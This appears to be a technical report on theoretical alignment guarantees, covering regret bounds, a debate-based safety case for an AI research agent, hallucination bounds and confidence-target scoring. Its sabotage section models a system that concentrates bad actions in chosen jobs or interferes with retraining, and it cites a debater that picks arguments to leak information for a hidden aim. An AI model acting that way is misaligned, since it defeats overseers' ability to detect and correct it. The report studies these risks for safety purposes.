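Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of alignment, found a related weakness in a regret bound that she had considered as a definition of alignment. The bound applies to an AI that learns what its user believes and wants, and it looks like the right criterion if the AI's starting assumptions allow for an accurate model of the user. But if the user's beliefs are too complex for the AI to model, she wrote, the bound "guarantees nothing". The AI might still exploit some regularities in those beliefs. Kosoy described the bound as not robust to scaling down, because a weaker system could be able to cause a catastrophe without being powerful enough to know that it shouldn't.

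An agnostic bound does better than this, since it still keeps the learner close to the best policy in its class. But this helps little if the best policy has the same weakness. Suppose the firm lets its assistant edit load tables, and no policy in the class can tell a deliberate safety margin from a mistake. Every policy then sometimes "corrects" a margin, and the learner with the lowest regret does so about as often as the best policy.

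Christiano's comparator partly addresses the objection because it only has to be as capable as the trained model. A weak model is compared with a weak aligned model, which could leave the load tables alone when unsure. Whether that aligned model is still competitive depends on how much work it declines. So the disagreement is over whether, at every level of capability, training can find a policy that does roughly as much useful work as the unaligned one and holds back when it should.

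Kosoy's own remedy was to add a requirement that running the AI should not make things worse than following a fairly safe baseline policy. A system can meet this requirement even without an accurate model of its user, because it can always fall back on the baseline. She saw a difficulty if the system also relies on debate, because an AI may become certain how a user would answer a question but cannot be certain that no rebuttal would change the user's mind.

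### The debate safety case

In a debate, two AI systems argue over an answer and a human, or a model that simulates one, judges part of the exchange. The hope is that an overseer can then reward correct answers to questions that are too hard to judge unaided. Buhl and colleagues apply this to an agent that does AI research inside a company. The agent works in the offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours at a time and replaces one to two weeks of human work. Their argument has four claims:

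1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system errs in at most a fraction $\varepsilon'$ of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate from drifting past a somewhat higher level $\varepsilon$ during deployment.
4. The system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome at an error rate of $\varepsilon$.

A pair of policies is in equilibrium if neither debater can raise its expected reward by switching to a different policy. The equilibrium is local if this holds only for small changes, and global if it holds for any change.

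Buhl and colleagues posted the paper on 6 May 2025 and revised it two days later. No 2026 revision is known. They presented it as a sketch with gaps and wrote that the argument was not strong with current techniques. Geoffrey Irving, one of the four authors, is leaving AISI to start an alignment nonprofit. In *Reflections on AISI*, he describes a portfolio of approaches and says that no single one is "all that likely to work".

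### The existence claim

The first of the four claims requires that an efficient pair of models in approximate global equilibrium exists, that training has settled into a local equilibrium, and that this local equilibrium is approximately global. The existence requirement plays the same role as realizability in a regret bound, because the second of the four claims gives an error rate only for global equilibria.

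Suppose that every debater the developer can train is poor at justifying true answers about soil mechanics. Training can still reach a point where neither debater can improve by switching to another trainable policy. But a better debater that the developer cannot train would win more often, so the pair is not in a global equilibrium and the second claim does not apply to it.

Buhl and colleagues want a proof of the existence claim. It would have to show that an equilibrium is possible when the second debater needs only a polynomial factor more computation than the first, meaning a factor that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem size. Such a proof would show that efficient players exist, but not that a particular network can reach them. The sketch therefore also needs the claim that training can find the equilibrium in a realistic time. The evidence for this is weak, as Buhl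 and colleagues admit. Efficient algorithms exist for similar games small enough to write out as a table, but debate is too large for that. A model may also know things through rules of thumb that take enormous arguments to justify step by step.

Others doubt the findability claim more strongly. When the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) posted a version of the sketch on a forum, one critic expected debaters to keep improving with more training, so the developer would never know when they were good enough. In its research agenda, UK AISI's alignment team acknowledges the deeper problem that, in some debate games, a dishonest player can quickly produce an argument that an honest player would need exponentially longer to refute. Honest policies would then be much harder to find than dishonest ones, which Christiano's argument has to rule out.

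Buhl and colleagues hoped that a forthcoming protocol would remove this advantage, and it appeared a month later in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One player, the prover, breaks its answer into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, assigns a probability to each. The main theorem requires that the conclusion not depend on a small set of evidence and that the prover make only claims whose answers the AIs know. At equilibrium, the prover then answers correctly with probability at least $1-5\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance specific to the theorem, so a tolerance of 0.2% allows errors on up to 1% of questions.

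The second condition is also a form of realizability, but the developer can partly check this one. If the AIs cannot break their arguments into well-supported claims that they can answer, the prover's expected reward at equilibrium falls below a known threshold. A developer who sees a low reward therefore knows something is missing. A high reward is probably less informative, since an estimator too weak to challenge the prover could also produce one.

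Lechner and colleagues also point out that a correct answer may have a winning strategy that the debaters never find, because the debaters do not know in advance what the judge will accept and have to learn it from verdicts. They construct cases in which opposing debaters can never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

### Where the floor comes from

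Unlike Christiano's derivation, the sketch does not need a perfect comparator, because its second claim allows an error rate of $\varepsilon'$ even at equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary procedure that spells out every possible argument and counterargument and has a simulated human judge each line. Debate is supposed to approximate the result with a tiny fraction of the work. The rate $\varepsilon'$ covers the tasks on which this procedure, or a slightly perturbed version of it, gives a wrong answer. Errors caused by a policy class that is too limited would be additional.

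In a footnote, they suggest what a regret bound for the whole argument might look like:

$$O\left(\rho k\sqrt{T} + \rho\varepsilon' T\right).$$

This is the bound we got by letting Christiano's best learnable model fall short, with $\varepsilon'$ in place of $\alpha$.

Wrong verdicts can raise the floor on errors further. Buhl and colleagues expect a judge's random errors to average out over training and worry only about systematic ones. Lechner and colleagues describe learning problems in which the best learner makes at most $d$ mistakes if every verdict is right, but any learner makes at least on the order of $dm$ mistakes if $m$ verdicts are wrong. With $d=10$, wrong verdicts in 1% of rounds could lead to wrong answers in roughly 10% of rounds. An opponent chooses which verdicts to corrupt in their model, so the result doesn't contradict the hope that random errors average out. The result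 also covers only faulty verdicts, because the class always contains the correct rule.

### Counting bad actions

The fourth claim has to connect an error rate to the harm it could cause. Standard learning theory treats the remaining errors as random, but UK AISI warns that an advanced model might strategically choose where to make them. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that every error has the worst possible outcome, as if the system were trying to do as much damage as training allows. For research sabotage, they define $Z$ as the number of bad actions needed for the sabotage to succeed, and argue that the agent cannot take that many in one job before the developers reset the datacentre.

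Suppose the company runs 500 jobs a year, each job takes 2,000 actions, and sabotage requires 30 bad actions within one job. Suppose also that the developer retrains after every action and that the constant factor in the bound is 1. Over the year's million actions, the bound then allows $1{,}000 + 1{,}000{,}000\,\varepsilon'$ bad actions. The next table applies this bound to different floors, first if the errors fall at random across all actions and then if the system can concentrate them in jobs it chooses.

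| Floor $\varepsilon'$ | Bad actions allowed per year | Average per job | Chance that a given job reaches 30, random errors | Jobs that can reach 30, concentrated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 2 | negligible | 33 |
| 0.5% | 6,000 | 12 | about 1 in 120,000 | 200 |
| 1% | 11,000 | 22 | about 6% | 366 |
| 2% | 21,000 | 42 | about 98% | 500 |

The average number of bad actions per job is a poor guide to the risk. At a floor of 1%, the average is 22, below the threshold of 30, but about 30 of the 500 jobs would still reach it by chance. At a floor of 0.5%, random errors are almost harmless, but a system that chooses when to take bad actions could sabotage 200 jobs.

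The floor also limits how much a longer run reduces the share of jobs a system could sabotage. Over 100 million actions, or 50,000 jobs, a system with no floor could sabotage at most 333 jobs (0.7%) by concentrating its errors, down from 6.7% in the first year. With a floor of 0.5%, it could sabotage 17,000 (34%), down only slightly from 40% in the first year.

Buhl and colleagues add a check on the paper each job produces. The developer trains a second version of the model as a checker, has it debate the paper several times, and uses the paper only if it passes every time. If each debate missed a false paper 10% of the time, independently of the others, five debates would let through one false paper in 100,000. But the checker presumably shares many of the agent's limits. If no available policy can spot a flaw, all five debates will miss it.

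One of the sketch's authors, replying to comments on the version UK AISI posted, agreed that the fourth claim was the weakest part. Their main concern was that the deployment set-up might not hold, for example because the agent interferes with retraining in the datacentre.

An error rate can also leave out actions that matter. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study a debater that argues for the right verdict but chooses among its winning arguments to serve a hidden aim. In their mathematical model, that aim is to reveal information unrelated to the question. A small bias in the debater's reports barely affects its chance of winning, yet the leaked information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. If the overseer scores only the verdict, this leakage doesn't count towards $\varepsilon$, so a developer could have a true bound on the error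 rate and still undercount the actions that contribute to $Z$.

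## Why every policy in a class may be dishonest

Christiano's argument and the debate safety case both assume that training can reach an honest or nearly honest policy. This assumption can fail in three ways. The class may contain no honest policy. Its only honest policies may be useless because they hardly ever answer. Or it may contain an honest, useful policy that does not minimise the loss, so training leads away from it.

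Classes with literally no honest policy are unusual. Almost any network architecture can represent an assistant that ignores its input and always replies "I don't know". *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) gives the example of a model whose only output is "I am a language model". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes an honest policy that can answer some questions, built from a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It gives the chemical symbol for gold, works out 3 + 8, and replies that it does not know when a question falls outside its range.

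In the engineering firm we left silent policies out of $\Pi$ by assuming that the developer also trains for usefulness. Whether any honest policy is left then depends on how much usefulness the developer demands. Suppose the best assistant that training can produce is certain to be right on 70% of the firm's questions, 90% likely to be right on another 20%, and 40% likely to be right on the last 10%, and that it can tell which group a question belongs to. If it answers everything, it asserts a falsehood on 2% + 6% = 8% of questions. It can reduce this to 2% by declining the hardest tenth, and to zero by answering only the questions it is certain to get right.

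With the same network and the same questions, a firm that accepts answers to 70% of its questions has an honest policy available, so its $\alpha_T$ is zero. A firm that insists on 90% has an $\alpha_T$ of 2%, and one that wants an answer to everything has an $\alpha_T$ of 8%. Better technology would not bring that 8% to zero, because some questions have no discoverable answer, as OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out. The safety arguments depend on whether the class contains an honest policy that is also competitive with the assistant the firm would otherwise use.

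### From generating text to judging it

If the assistant has to answer, its dishonesty rate depends on how well the network can tell true answers from false ones. Kalai and colleagues made this precise for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. They call plausible falsehoods hallucinations and treat them as one kind of error among others.

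The plausible texts form a set $\mathcal{X}$, split into valid texts $\mathcal{V}$ and errors $\mathcal{E}$. The training text comes from a distribution $p$ that contains no errors. The trained model is another distribution, $\hat{p}$, and its error rate $\mathrm{err}$ is the probability that it generates a text in $\mathcal{E}$.

Next they set up a test. Half the time the test item is a text from $p$, which is valid, and half the time it is an error picked uniformly at random from $\mathcal{E}$. A classifier has to label each item as valid or not. Any language model can act as this classifier, by accepting a text if $\hat{p}(x) > 1/|\mathcal{E}|$ and rejecting it otherwise. If $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the share of items it mislabels (the letters stand for "is it valid"), then

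$$\mathrm{err} \ge 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta.$$

The fraction is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. For example, a birthday has 364 wrong dates for each right one. The miscalibration $\delta$ is the difference between the total probability that the model assigns to the set of texts it accepts and the total probability that $p$ assigns to that set.

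The proof deals separately with the two ways to mislabel an item:

1. Suppose the classifier accepts an error. The model generates that text with probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, while the test presents it with probability $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$. The model therefore generates accepted errors at least twice as often as the test presents them.
2. Suppose the classifier rejects valid texts. The test presents them half as often as they occur in $p$. Apart from $\delta$, the model gives the rejected texts the same total probability as $p$ does. Valid texts can take up at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of that, since each has a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so the rest must fall on errors.

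Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small. Its loss, cross-entropy, is the average of $-\log \hat{p}(x)$ over the training text. If $\delta$ is not zero, scaling the probabilities of all the accepted texts up or down by a common factor could lower this loss. A model at a minimum of the loss therefore has a $\delta$ of about zero, provided its class is rich enough to make the adjustment.

### Families that cannot represent the rule

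The inequality applies to whichever model training returns. To bring in the class, Kalai and colleagues borrow the agnostic learning of Kearns and colleagues. They take every setting $\theta$ of the weights and every threshold $t$, and let $g_{\theta,t}$ be the classifier that accepts response $r$ to prompt $c$ if $\hat{p}_\theta(r \mid c) > t$. The family of all these classifiers is $\mathcal{G}$, and

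$$\mathrm{opt}(\mathcal{G}) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \Pr_{x \sim D}\left[g(x) \ne f(x)\right],$$

where $D$ is the fifty-fifty test and $f$ gives the correct label. This is the approximation error of the family at judging validity. The error rate of any model in the family is at least $2\,\mathrm{opt}(\mathcal{G})$, less the two corrections above.

The corrections disappear for a multiple-choice exam with exactly one valid response to each prompt and no option to abstain. If every prompt has at least $C$ choices, then

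$$\mathrm{err} \ge 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right)\mathrm{opt}(\mathcal{G}).$$

To prove this, Kalai and colleagues draw the threshold $t$ uniformly between 0 and 1, so that the classifier accepts each response with the probability that the model would generate it. It then rejects the correct response with probability $\mathrm{err}$ on average, and since correct responses make up half the test, this adds $\mathrm{err}/2$ to the mislabelled share. Each question has at least $C-1$ wrong options, so accepting wrong answers adds at most $\mathrm{err}/(2(C-1))$. The average mislabelled share is therefore at most $\mathrm{err} \cdot C/(2(C-1))$. The best classifier in $\mathcal{G}$ mislabels no more than this average, and rearranging gives the bound. With four choices and an $\mathrm{opt}(\mathcal{G})$ of 10%, every model in the family errs on at least 15% of questions.

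Unlike the general bound, this one has no calibration term, so it also covers models after any amount of further training.

Trigram models, which were common in the 1980s and 1990s, give a clean example. They predict each word from the two words before it. Consider two prompts that are equally likely, "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". The valid completions are "her mind" and "his mind" respectively, and each is an error after the other prompt. Both prompts end in "out of", so the model gives "her mind" the same probability $h$ in both cases, and "his mind" gets $1-h$. It errs with probability $1-h$ on the first prompt and $h$ on the second, and the average is

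$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-h) + \tfrac{1}{2}h = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The general bound gives the same number. Every classifier in the family treats a completion identically after both prompts, so it mislabels exactly half of the items. So $\mathrm{opt}(\mathcal{G})$ is 1/2, and with $C=2$ the bound is 1/2. No amount of training data would help a trigram model here. If it could decline to continue any sentence after "out of", it would be honest again, but it would also leave unfinished many sentences that it could have finished correctly.

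Kalai and colleagues give letter counting as a modern example of a poor model. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open language model, how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and told it to give just the number, if it knew. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3 every time. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and reliably reached the right answer, 1. The task is hard partly because these models receive text in chunks, here D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than separate letters.

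Unlike the trigram example, the contrast between V3 and R1 does not establish that the errors come from the model class. R1 grew out of the same base model as V3, so the architecture was not the obstacle. R1 differs in its training and in having room to work before answering. If no setting of V3's weights can count letters in a single step, its mistakes are approximation error for the class of models that must answer at once, and the class that may reason first does not have this error. If some setting can, V3's mistakes come from its training. Ten trials on one word cannot separate these explanations. Kalai and colleagues work out $\mathrm{opt}(\mathcal{G})$ only for trigram models, so their paper does not show how large it is for a current network.

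### Facts that appear only once

A network can also be wrong about something it could easily represent. Many facts follow no pattern, so a model that has not seen them can't work them out. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) showed that a calibrated model generates false statements about such facts at a rate close to the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training data. The 2025 paper extended the result to prompts and to training text that includes some "I don't know" replies.

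In the extended version, each prompt has one correct answer, chosen at random from the possible responses, so nothing else in the data gives a clue to it. The singleton rate $\mathrm{sr}$ is the number of prompts that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number $N$ of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\mathrm{err} + \delta \ge \mathrm{sr} - \left(\frac{2}{m} + \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}\right),$$

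where $m$ is the smallest number of wrong responses that any prompt has. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. With a billion training examples, the terms in brackets take off only about one percentage point.

The reason for counting facts that appear once comes from Alan Turing, who found that the share of a sample made up of items seen exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If many people's birth dates appear in just one obituary, there are probably many others whose birth dates appear in none.

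Kalai and colleagues also show that the bound is nearly tight, by constructing a calibrated model that errs at about the singleton rate. It memorises every answer it has seen. For a new prompt, it declines as often as such prompts are declined in the training text, and otherwise picks a response at random. The random picks only keep the model calibrated. A model that declined every new prompt would make no errors, but its $\delta$ would be about 20% in the birthday example, which makes the bound trivial. The theorem therefore shows that the pretraining loss selects a policy that guesses, not that the class lacks an honest policy. Kalai and Vempala warn readers not to conclude that hallucination is inevitable.

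*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the 2025 paper, counts arbitrary facts as estimation error and poor models such as the trigram as approximation error. The first label is right as long as the class can store the facts. Suppose the staff ask about 10,000 yes-or-no facts, each a coin flip to anyone who has not looked it up, and the assistant has to answer before it learns which answer is right. The staff will see about 5,000 wrong answers whatever policies the class contains. If the class can represent every possible pattern of answers, one of its policies gets them all right, and the 5,000 falsehoods are regret. If the class holds only 1,000 policies that answer independently of one another, the best of them will probably still get about 4,840 wrong, so nearly all the assistant's falsehoods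 are approximation error.

Models have been notorious for inventing references to published articles. There is no statistical reason for them to do so, because most articles appear many times in training text, on publishers' pages and in other papers. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible cause, since a network's parameters must encode much more than article titles. As a remedy, they mention having the model consult a database when it answers, even one compiled from the same training text.

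### Hard problems, unfamiliar questions and errors in the data

Some questions have an answer that nobody can compute in a reasonable time. Kalai and colleagues use the prompt "What is the decryption of $h$?", where $h$ is a message in a secure code. In their terms a classifier $\beta$-breaks the code if it mislabels at most a share $(1-\beta)/2$ of the items in the fifty-fifty test, so $\beta = 0$ is no better than tossing a coin. A model that does not $\beta$-break the code gives wrong decryptions with a probability of at least

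$$1 - \beta - \frac{2}{|\mathcal{M}|-1} - \delta,$$

where $|\mathcal{M}|$ is the number of possible messages. With a $\beta$ of 1% and a million messages, that is 99% less $\delta$.

They do not say whether this case is approximation or estimation error, and the answer depends on the key. If every question uses a new key, no policy that runs in reasonable time can answer, so a class of such policies has approximation error. If the key never changes, some setting of the weights includes it and decrypts everything. The class then contains an honest and useful policy, but a developer without the key has no practical way to find it, so the search fails. The fixed-key version poses a difficulty for Christiano's argument, which requires that the aligned model can be found, not just that it exists.

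Unfamiliar questions are a milder problem. A model may answer trick questions like "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" badly because it has seen few of them. More of the old training text may not reduce this estimation error, but retraining on the questions that the firm's staff ask should.

Errors in the training text fit neither category well. A model that matches its training text perfectly will repeat the misconceptions in it. More text from the same sources will not help, because the policy with the lowest loss asserts falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues report that later stages of training reduce some of these errors, such as conspiracy theories. That reduction depends on who judges the later stages, and an overseer whom the model can deceive would let the errors return.

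### Losses that an honest policy does not minimise

Pretraining is also limited because it shows a model only what people have written and never marks anything as wrong. Kalavasis and colleagues studied what can be learned from valid examples alone. An unknown language $K$ is one of a possibly infinite list of candidates, and the learner sees random strings from it. The learner is consistent if, given enough examples, it generates only new strings that belong to $K$. It has breadth if it can also generate every string in $K$ that it has not yet seen. Kleinberg and Mullainathan had shown that consistency alone is achievable for every such list. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that for most lists, a large group of generators, including those that predict the next word, cannot have both consistency and breadth.

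Both become possible when the learner also sees strings outside $K$. The firm's overseer does something similar by marking answers as false, so retraining on these verdicts can in principle do what pretraining on accurate text cannot. These results concern abstract languages in the limit and give no error rate for any real assistant.

Verdicts help only if honesty can be optimal under the scoring rule. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never optimal under such a rule, whatever the model believes. An abstention always scores zero, while at least one of the finitely many possible answers has some chance of being correct and therefore an expected score above zero. For example, a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so its expected score is higher than that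 of admitting ignorance.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives some, but under its instructions graders may still rank such a reply below a fair answer that contains factual errors. They report an example of the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini scores slightly higher than GPT-5-mini on plain accuracy, although o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters of its answers wrong, while GPT-5-mini often declined.

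If the firm's overseer grades in this way, the policy with the lowest judged loss answers every question, and the assistant in our example ends up giving false answers about 8% of the time. Low regret makes matters worse because it keeps the learner close to that policy. The loss we have used so far has the opposite defect, since a silent policy minimises it.

### Confidence targets

A scoring rule with a confidence target lies between these extremes. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the target $t$ in the question itself. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's answer has a probability $q$ of being correct, its expected score is

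$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{q-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $q > t$.

For $t = 0.75$ the penalty is $0.75/0.25 = 3$ points. An answer that is 80% likely to be correct earns $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ points on average, so the model should give it. At 70% the average is $0.7 - 0.3 \times 3 = -0.2$, so the model should decline. The journal version has the penalty as 3, but the 2025 preprint has 2, which would put the break-even point at two thirds.

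The next table shows the scores of four policies for the engineering firm's assistant, per 100 questions, under three targets with penalties of 0, 3 and 19 points.

| Policy | False answers | Score at $t=0$ | Score at $t=0.75$ | Score at $t=0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 8 | 92 | 68 | −60 |
| Declines the hardest tenth | 2 | 88 | 82 | 50 |
| Answers only when certain | 0 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
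| Never answers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four policies are in the class throughout. The honest policy that completes 70% of the work scores best only when the target is very high. At $t=0.75$, the best policy asserts some falsehoods. This is the right result, because that target tolerates wrong answers up to a quarter of the time.

We can turn the rule into a loss between 0 and 1 by assigning 0 to a correct answer, $1-t$ to declining and 1 to a falsehood. Hedge's regret bound then applies unchanged, but it bounds the combined loss from falsehoods and declining. At $t = 0.75$, a policy that declines the hardest tenth of questions and asserts falsehoods on 2% of all questions has an average loss of $0.02 + 0.25 \times 0.10 = 0.045$. A learner with zero regret could have the same average loss by never declining and asserting falsehoods on 4.5% of questions, more than twice that policy's rate.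 A developer who wants to limit falsehoods therefore needs something other than the regret bound on this loss.

One model cannot suit every user unless the prompt states the target $t$. Otherwise, a cautious model scores better under one penalty and a bold one under another. Once the target is stated, a single policy can in principle be best at every $t$ by answering whenever its chance of being correct exceeds $t$.

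### Whether models can learn to abstain

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) bluntly criticizes this account. It argues that a language model only generates text, so better incentives could not bring out an alternative to what OpenAI calls guessing. They would change the style of the output, but the model would still need to make things up. This is partly right. "I don't know" is generated text like any other, and the theorems don't ensure that a model produces it when it lacks the fact. But a policy that always declines clearly exists, so the dispute is about whether training can make a model decline on the right questions.

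Telling a model the scoring rule is not enough to make it honest. In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues gave the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with the scoring rule in the prompt. The models abstained more when the penalty for a wrong answer was higher. Yet at penalties of 3 and 9 points all four scored below zero, so always declining would have beaten them. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means fewer than three quarters of the answers a model gave were correct. These were frontier models in late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

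The same experiment shows why developers might hesitate to fix this. It tested a simple check in which the model answers twice and declines if it judges the two answers inconsistent. Under plain accuracy, the check reduced the number of false answers but lowered every model's score, for example from 0.71 to 0.61 for Gemini 3 Pro. When the prompt stated the rule and, if there was no penalty, asked the model to choose the better of its two answers, the check raised the scores of all four models at every penalty.

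Changing the training reward has larger effects, some of them unwelcome. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compares ways of rewarding a model for stating accurate confidence in its answers. Two of them, the log loss and the Brier score, are standard rules that give accurate confidence the best expected score. Training on them alone reduced the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy from 53% to less than 1%, but it also reduced the share of correct answers from 31% to 0.08% and 0.55%, respectively. The model had presumably learned to give no real answers, or to attach almost no confidence to them. Training on a modified log loss produced 72% correct answers with a gap of 6%, so the class contained better policies, and the reward was responsible for the useless ones.

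*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a similar dependence on the judge. A yes-or-no reward for factual correctness led Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to correct factual errors while keeping the relevant detail. A language-model judge, by contrast, gave more weight to elaborate answers. The comparison rests partly on selected examples, so it is suggestive at best.

Training one model to follow a target that changes from prompt to prompt was harder. An early attempt rewarded answers by the $t/(1-t)$ rule with randomly chosen targets, but the model's rate of false answers hardly changed with the target. Some researchers concluded that a single model lacks the capacity to handle every level of risk, which would make the failure a limitation of the policy class. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the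 failure to the training algorithm instead.

The algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Most groups contain only one or two different rewards. If all the rewards are the same, the group provides no training signal. If there are two, the division removes the effect of the penalty's size. In a group with six correct answers and two wrong ones, each correct answer gets an adjusted reward of 0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73, whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point or 9.

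He and colleagues dropped the division. They also multiplied all the rewards by a factor that shrinks as the target rises, so that the very large penalties near $t = 1$ would not dominate the other rewards. The factor is the same for every outcome, so it does not change the rule for when to answer. With a 4-billion-parameter model and eight benchmarks, raising the target from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of declined questions from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the remaining questions rose from about 68% to 81%. If we multiply the average share of questions answered by the average error rate, the model asserted a falsehood on roughly a quarter of all questions at the low target and a tenth at the high one.

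This is good evidence against the view that models can only guess, and it removes one reason to think the class was to blame. But at a target of 0.9, almost one answer in five was still wrong, so the model either misjudged its own chances or had not fully learned the rule. The experiments also did not train with targets above 0.9. An engineering firm that accepts one false answer in a hundred would need a target of 0.99, where the original rule deducts 99 points for each mistake.

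## How a small shortfall grows over long sequences

So far, this report has treated an answer as one round with one verdict. In practice, a model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and an agent may take a thousand actions to finish a job. An early slip changes the situation for every later step, so a policy that is almost honest at each step can be much less honest over the whole sequence. The size of this drop depends partly on the training method.

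### Copying an honest demonstrator

Suppose the firm has a senior engineer who never asserts a falsehood, and the developer trains the assistant to write what she would have written. This is imitation learning, and the engineer is the demonstrator. Pretraining works the same way on a huge scale, with the people who wrote the training text as demonstrators. Because the engineer can visit a building site and the assistant cannot, no setting of the assistant's weights reproduces all her answers, so her honest policy is outside the class.

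The horizon $H$ is the number of steps in a sequence, here the number of tokens in an answer. The Hellinger distance measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If the engineer produces the complete answer $y$ with probability $P(y)$ and the assistant produces it with probability $Q(y)$, the squared distance is

$$D^2(P,Q) = \sum_y \left(\sqrt{P(y)} - \sqrt{Q(y)}\right)^2,$$

averaged over the questions. It is 0 if the two always behave alike and 2 if they never give the same answer. If a complete answer earns a reward between 0 and 1, the assistant's expected reward is at most $D$ below the engineer's.

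Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, ask how close a trained policy $\hat\pi$ can come to a demonstrator whom the class may not contain. Write $P^*$ for the demonstrator's distribution and $P^\pi$ for that of a policy $\pi$. The guarantee they want has the form

$$D^2(P^{\hat\pi}, P^*) \le C_{\mathrm{apx}} \cdot \min_{\pi \in \Pi} D^2(P^\pi, P^*) + \varepsilon_{\mathrm{stat}}^2(n),$$

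where the last term shrinks to zero as the number $n$ of demonstrations grows. The minimum is the shortfall of the class, and $C_{\mathrm{apx}}$ is the approximation factor, by which the learning method multiplies that shortfall. In the regret bounds for single rounds this factor was 1.

If the class contains the demonstrator, the minimum is zero, so there is no shortfall to grow with length. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that ordinary next-token training then reaches a squared distance of at most $2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$ with probability $1-\delta$. For answers of any length, this bound is about 0.0004 with a million policies, 100,000 demonstrations and a $\delta$ of 1%.

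Their experiments are consistent with this. They trained imitators with the same network architecture as the demonstrator, so the demonstrator was in the class. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the imitator's loss relative to the demonstrator did not grow with the length of the episode. It did grow in a third task, closing a sequence of open brackets in the right order, where longer sequences seemed to require a more complex network to represent the demonstrator. A class that contains an honest demonstrator for short jobs may therefore not contain one for long jobs.

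When the demonstrator is outside the policy class, the error from next-token training can grow with the sequence length $H$. Rohatgi and colleagues give cases in which the best policy in the class has a squared distance of $\varepsilon^2$ from the demonstrator, but next-token training settles on one with a squared distance of order $H\varepsilon^2$. With $\varepsilon^2 = 0.0001$ and $H = 1{,}000$, and ignoring constants, the squared distance rises to 0.1. The possible loss of reward is the square root of the squared distance, so it rises from about 1% to about 32%.

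A tighter bound on false answers holds if the engineer never gives one. For each false answer $y$, $P(y) = 0$, so its term in the sum is just $Q(y)$. The assistant's rate of false answers is therefore at most the squared distance. In the same example, this limit rises from 0.01% to about 10%. Both figures are lower than before, but the increase is a factor of 1,000 instead of 32. Foster and colleagues prove a similar bound, with an extra factor of 4, for any reward between 0 and 1 when the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation.

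### Why next-token training can choose the worse policy

Next-token training minimises cross-entropy, also called the log loss, which adds up over the tokens the demonstrator wrote. A small example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the engineer has one fixed answer of 1,000 tokens to every question and the class contains two policies:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Copies her exactly, except on 1 question in 10,000, where it gives each of her tokens a probability of 10% | Gives each of her tokens a probability of 99.98% on every question |
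| Average log loss per answer | 0.230 | 0.200 |
| Answers with at least one wrong token | 0.01% | 18% |

Policy A fails on only one question in 10,000, but each failure adds $1{,}000 \times \ln 10 \approx 2{,}300$ to its log loss, which raises the average by 0.23. Policy B's log loss is only 0.0002 per token, which adds up to 0.2 over 1,000 tokens. Next-token training with unlimited data therefore chooses policy B, whose answers contain an error about 1,800 times as often. If policy A gave even one of the engineer's tokens a probability of zero, its average log loss would be infinite, and training would choose any alternative with finite loss, however bad.

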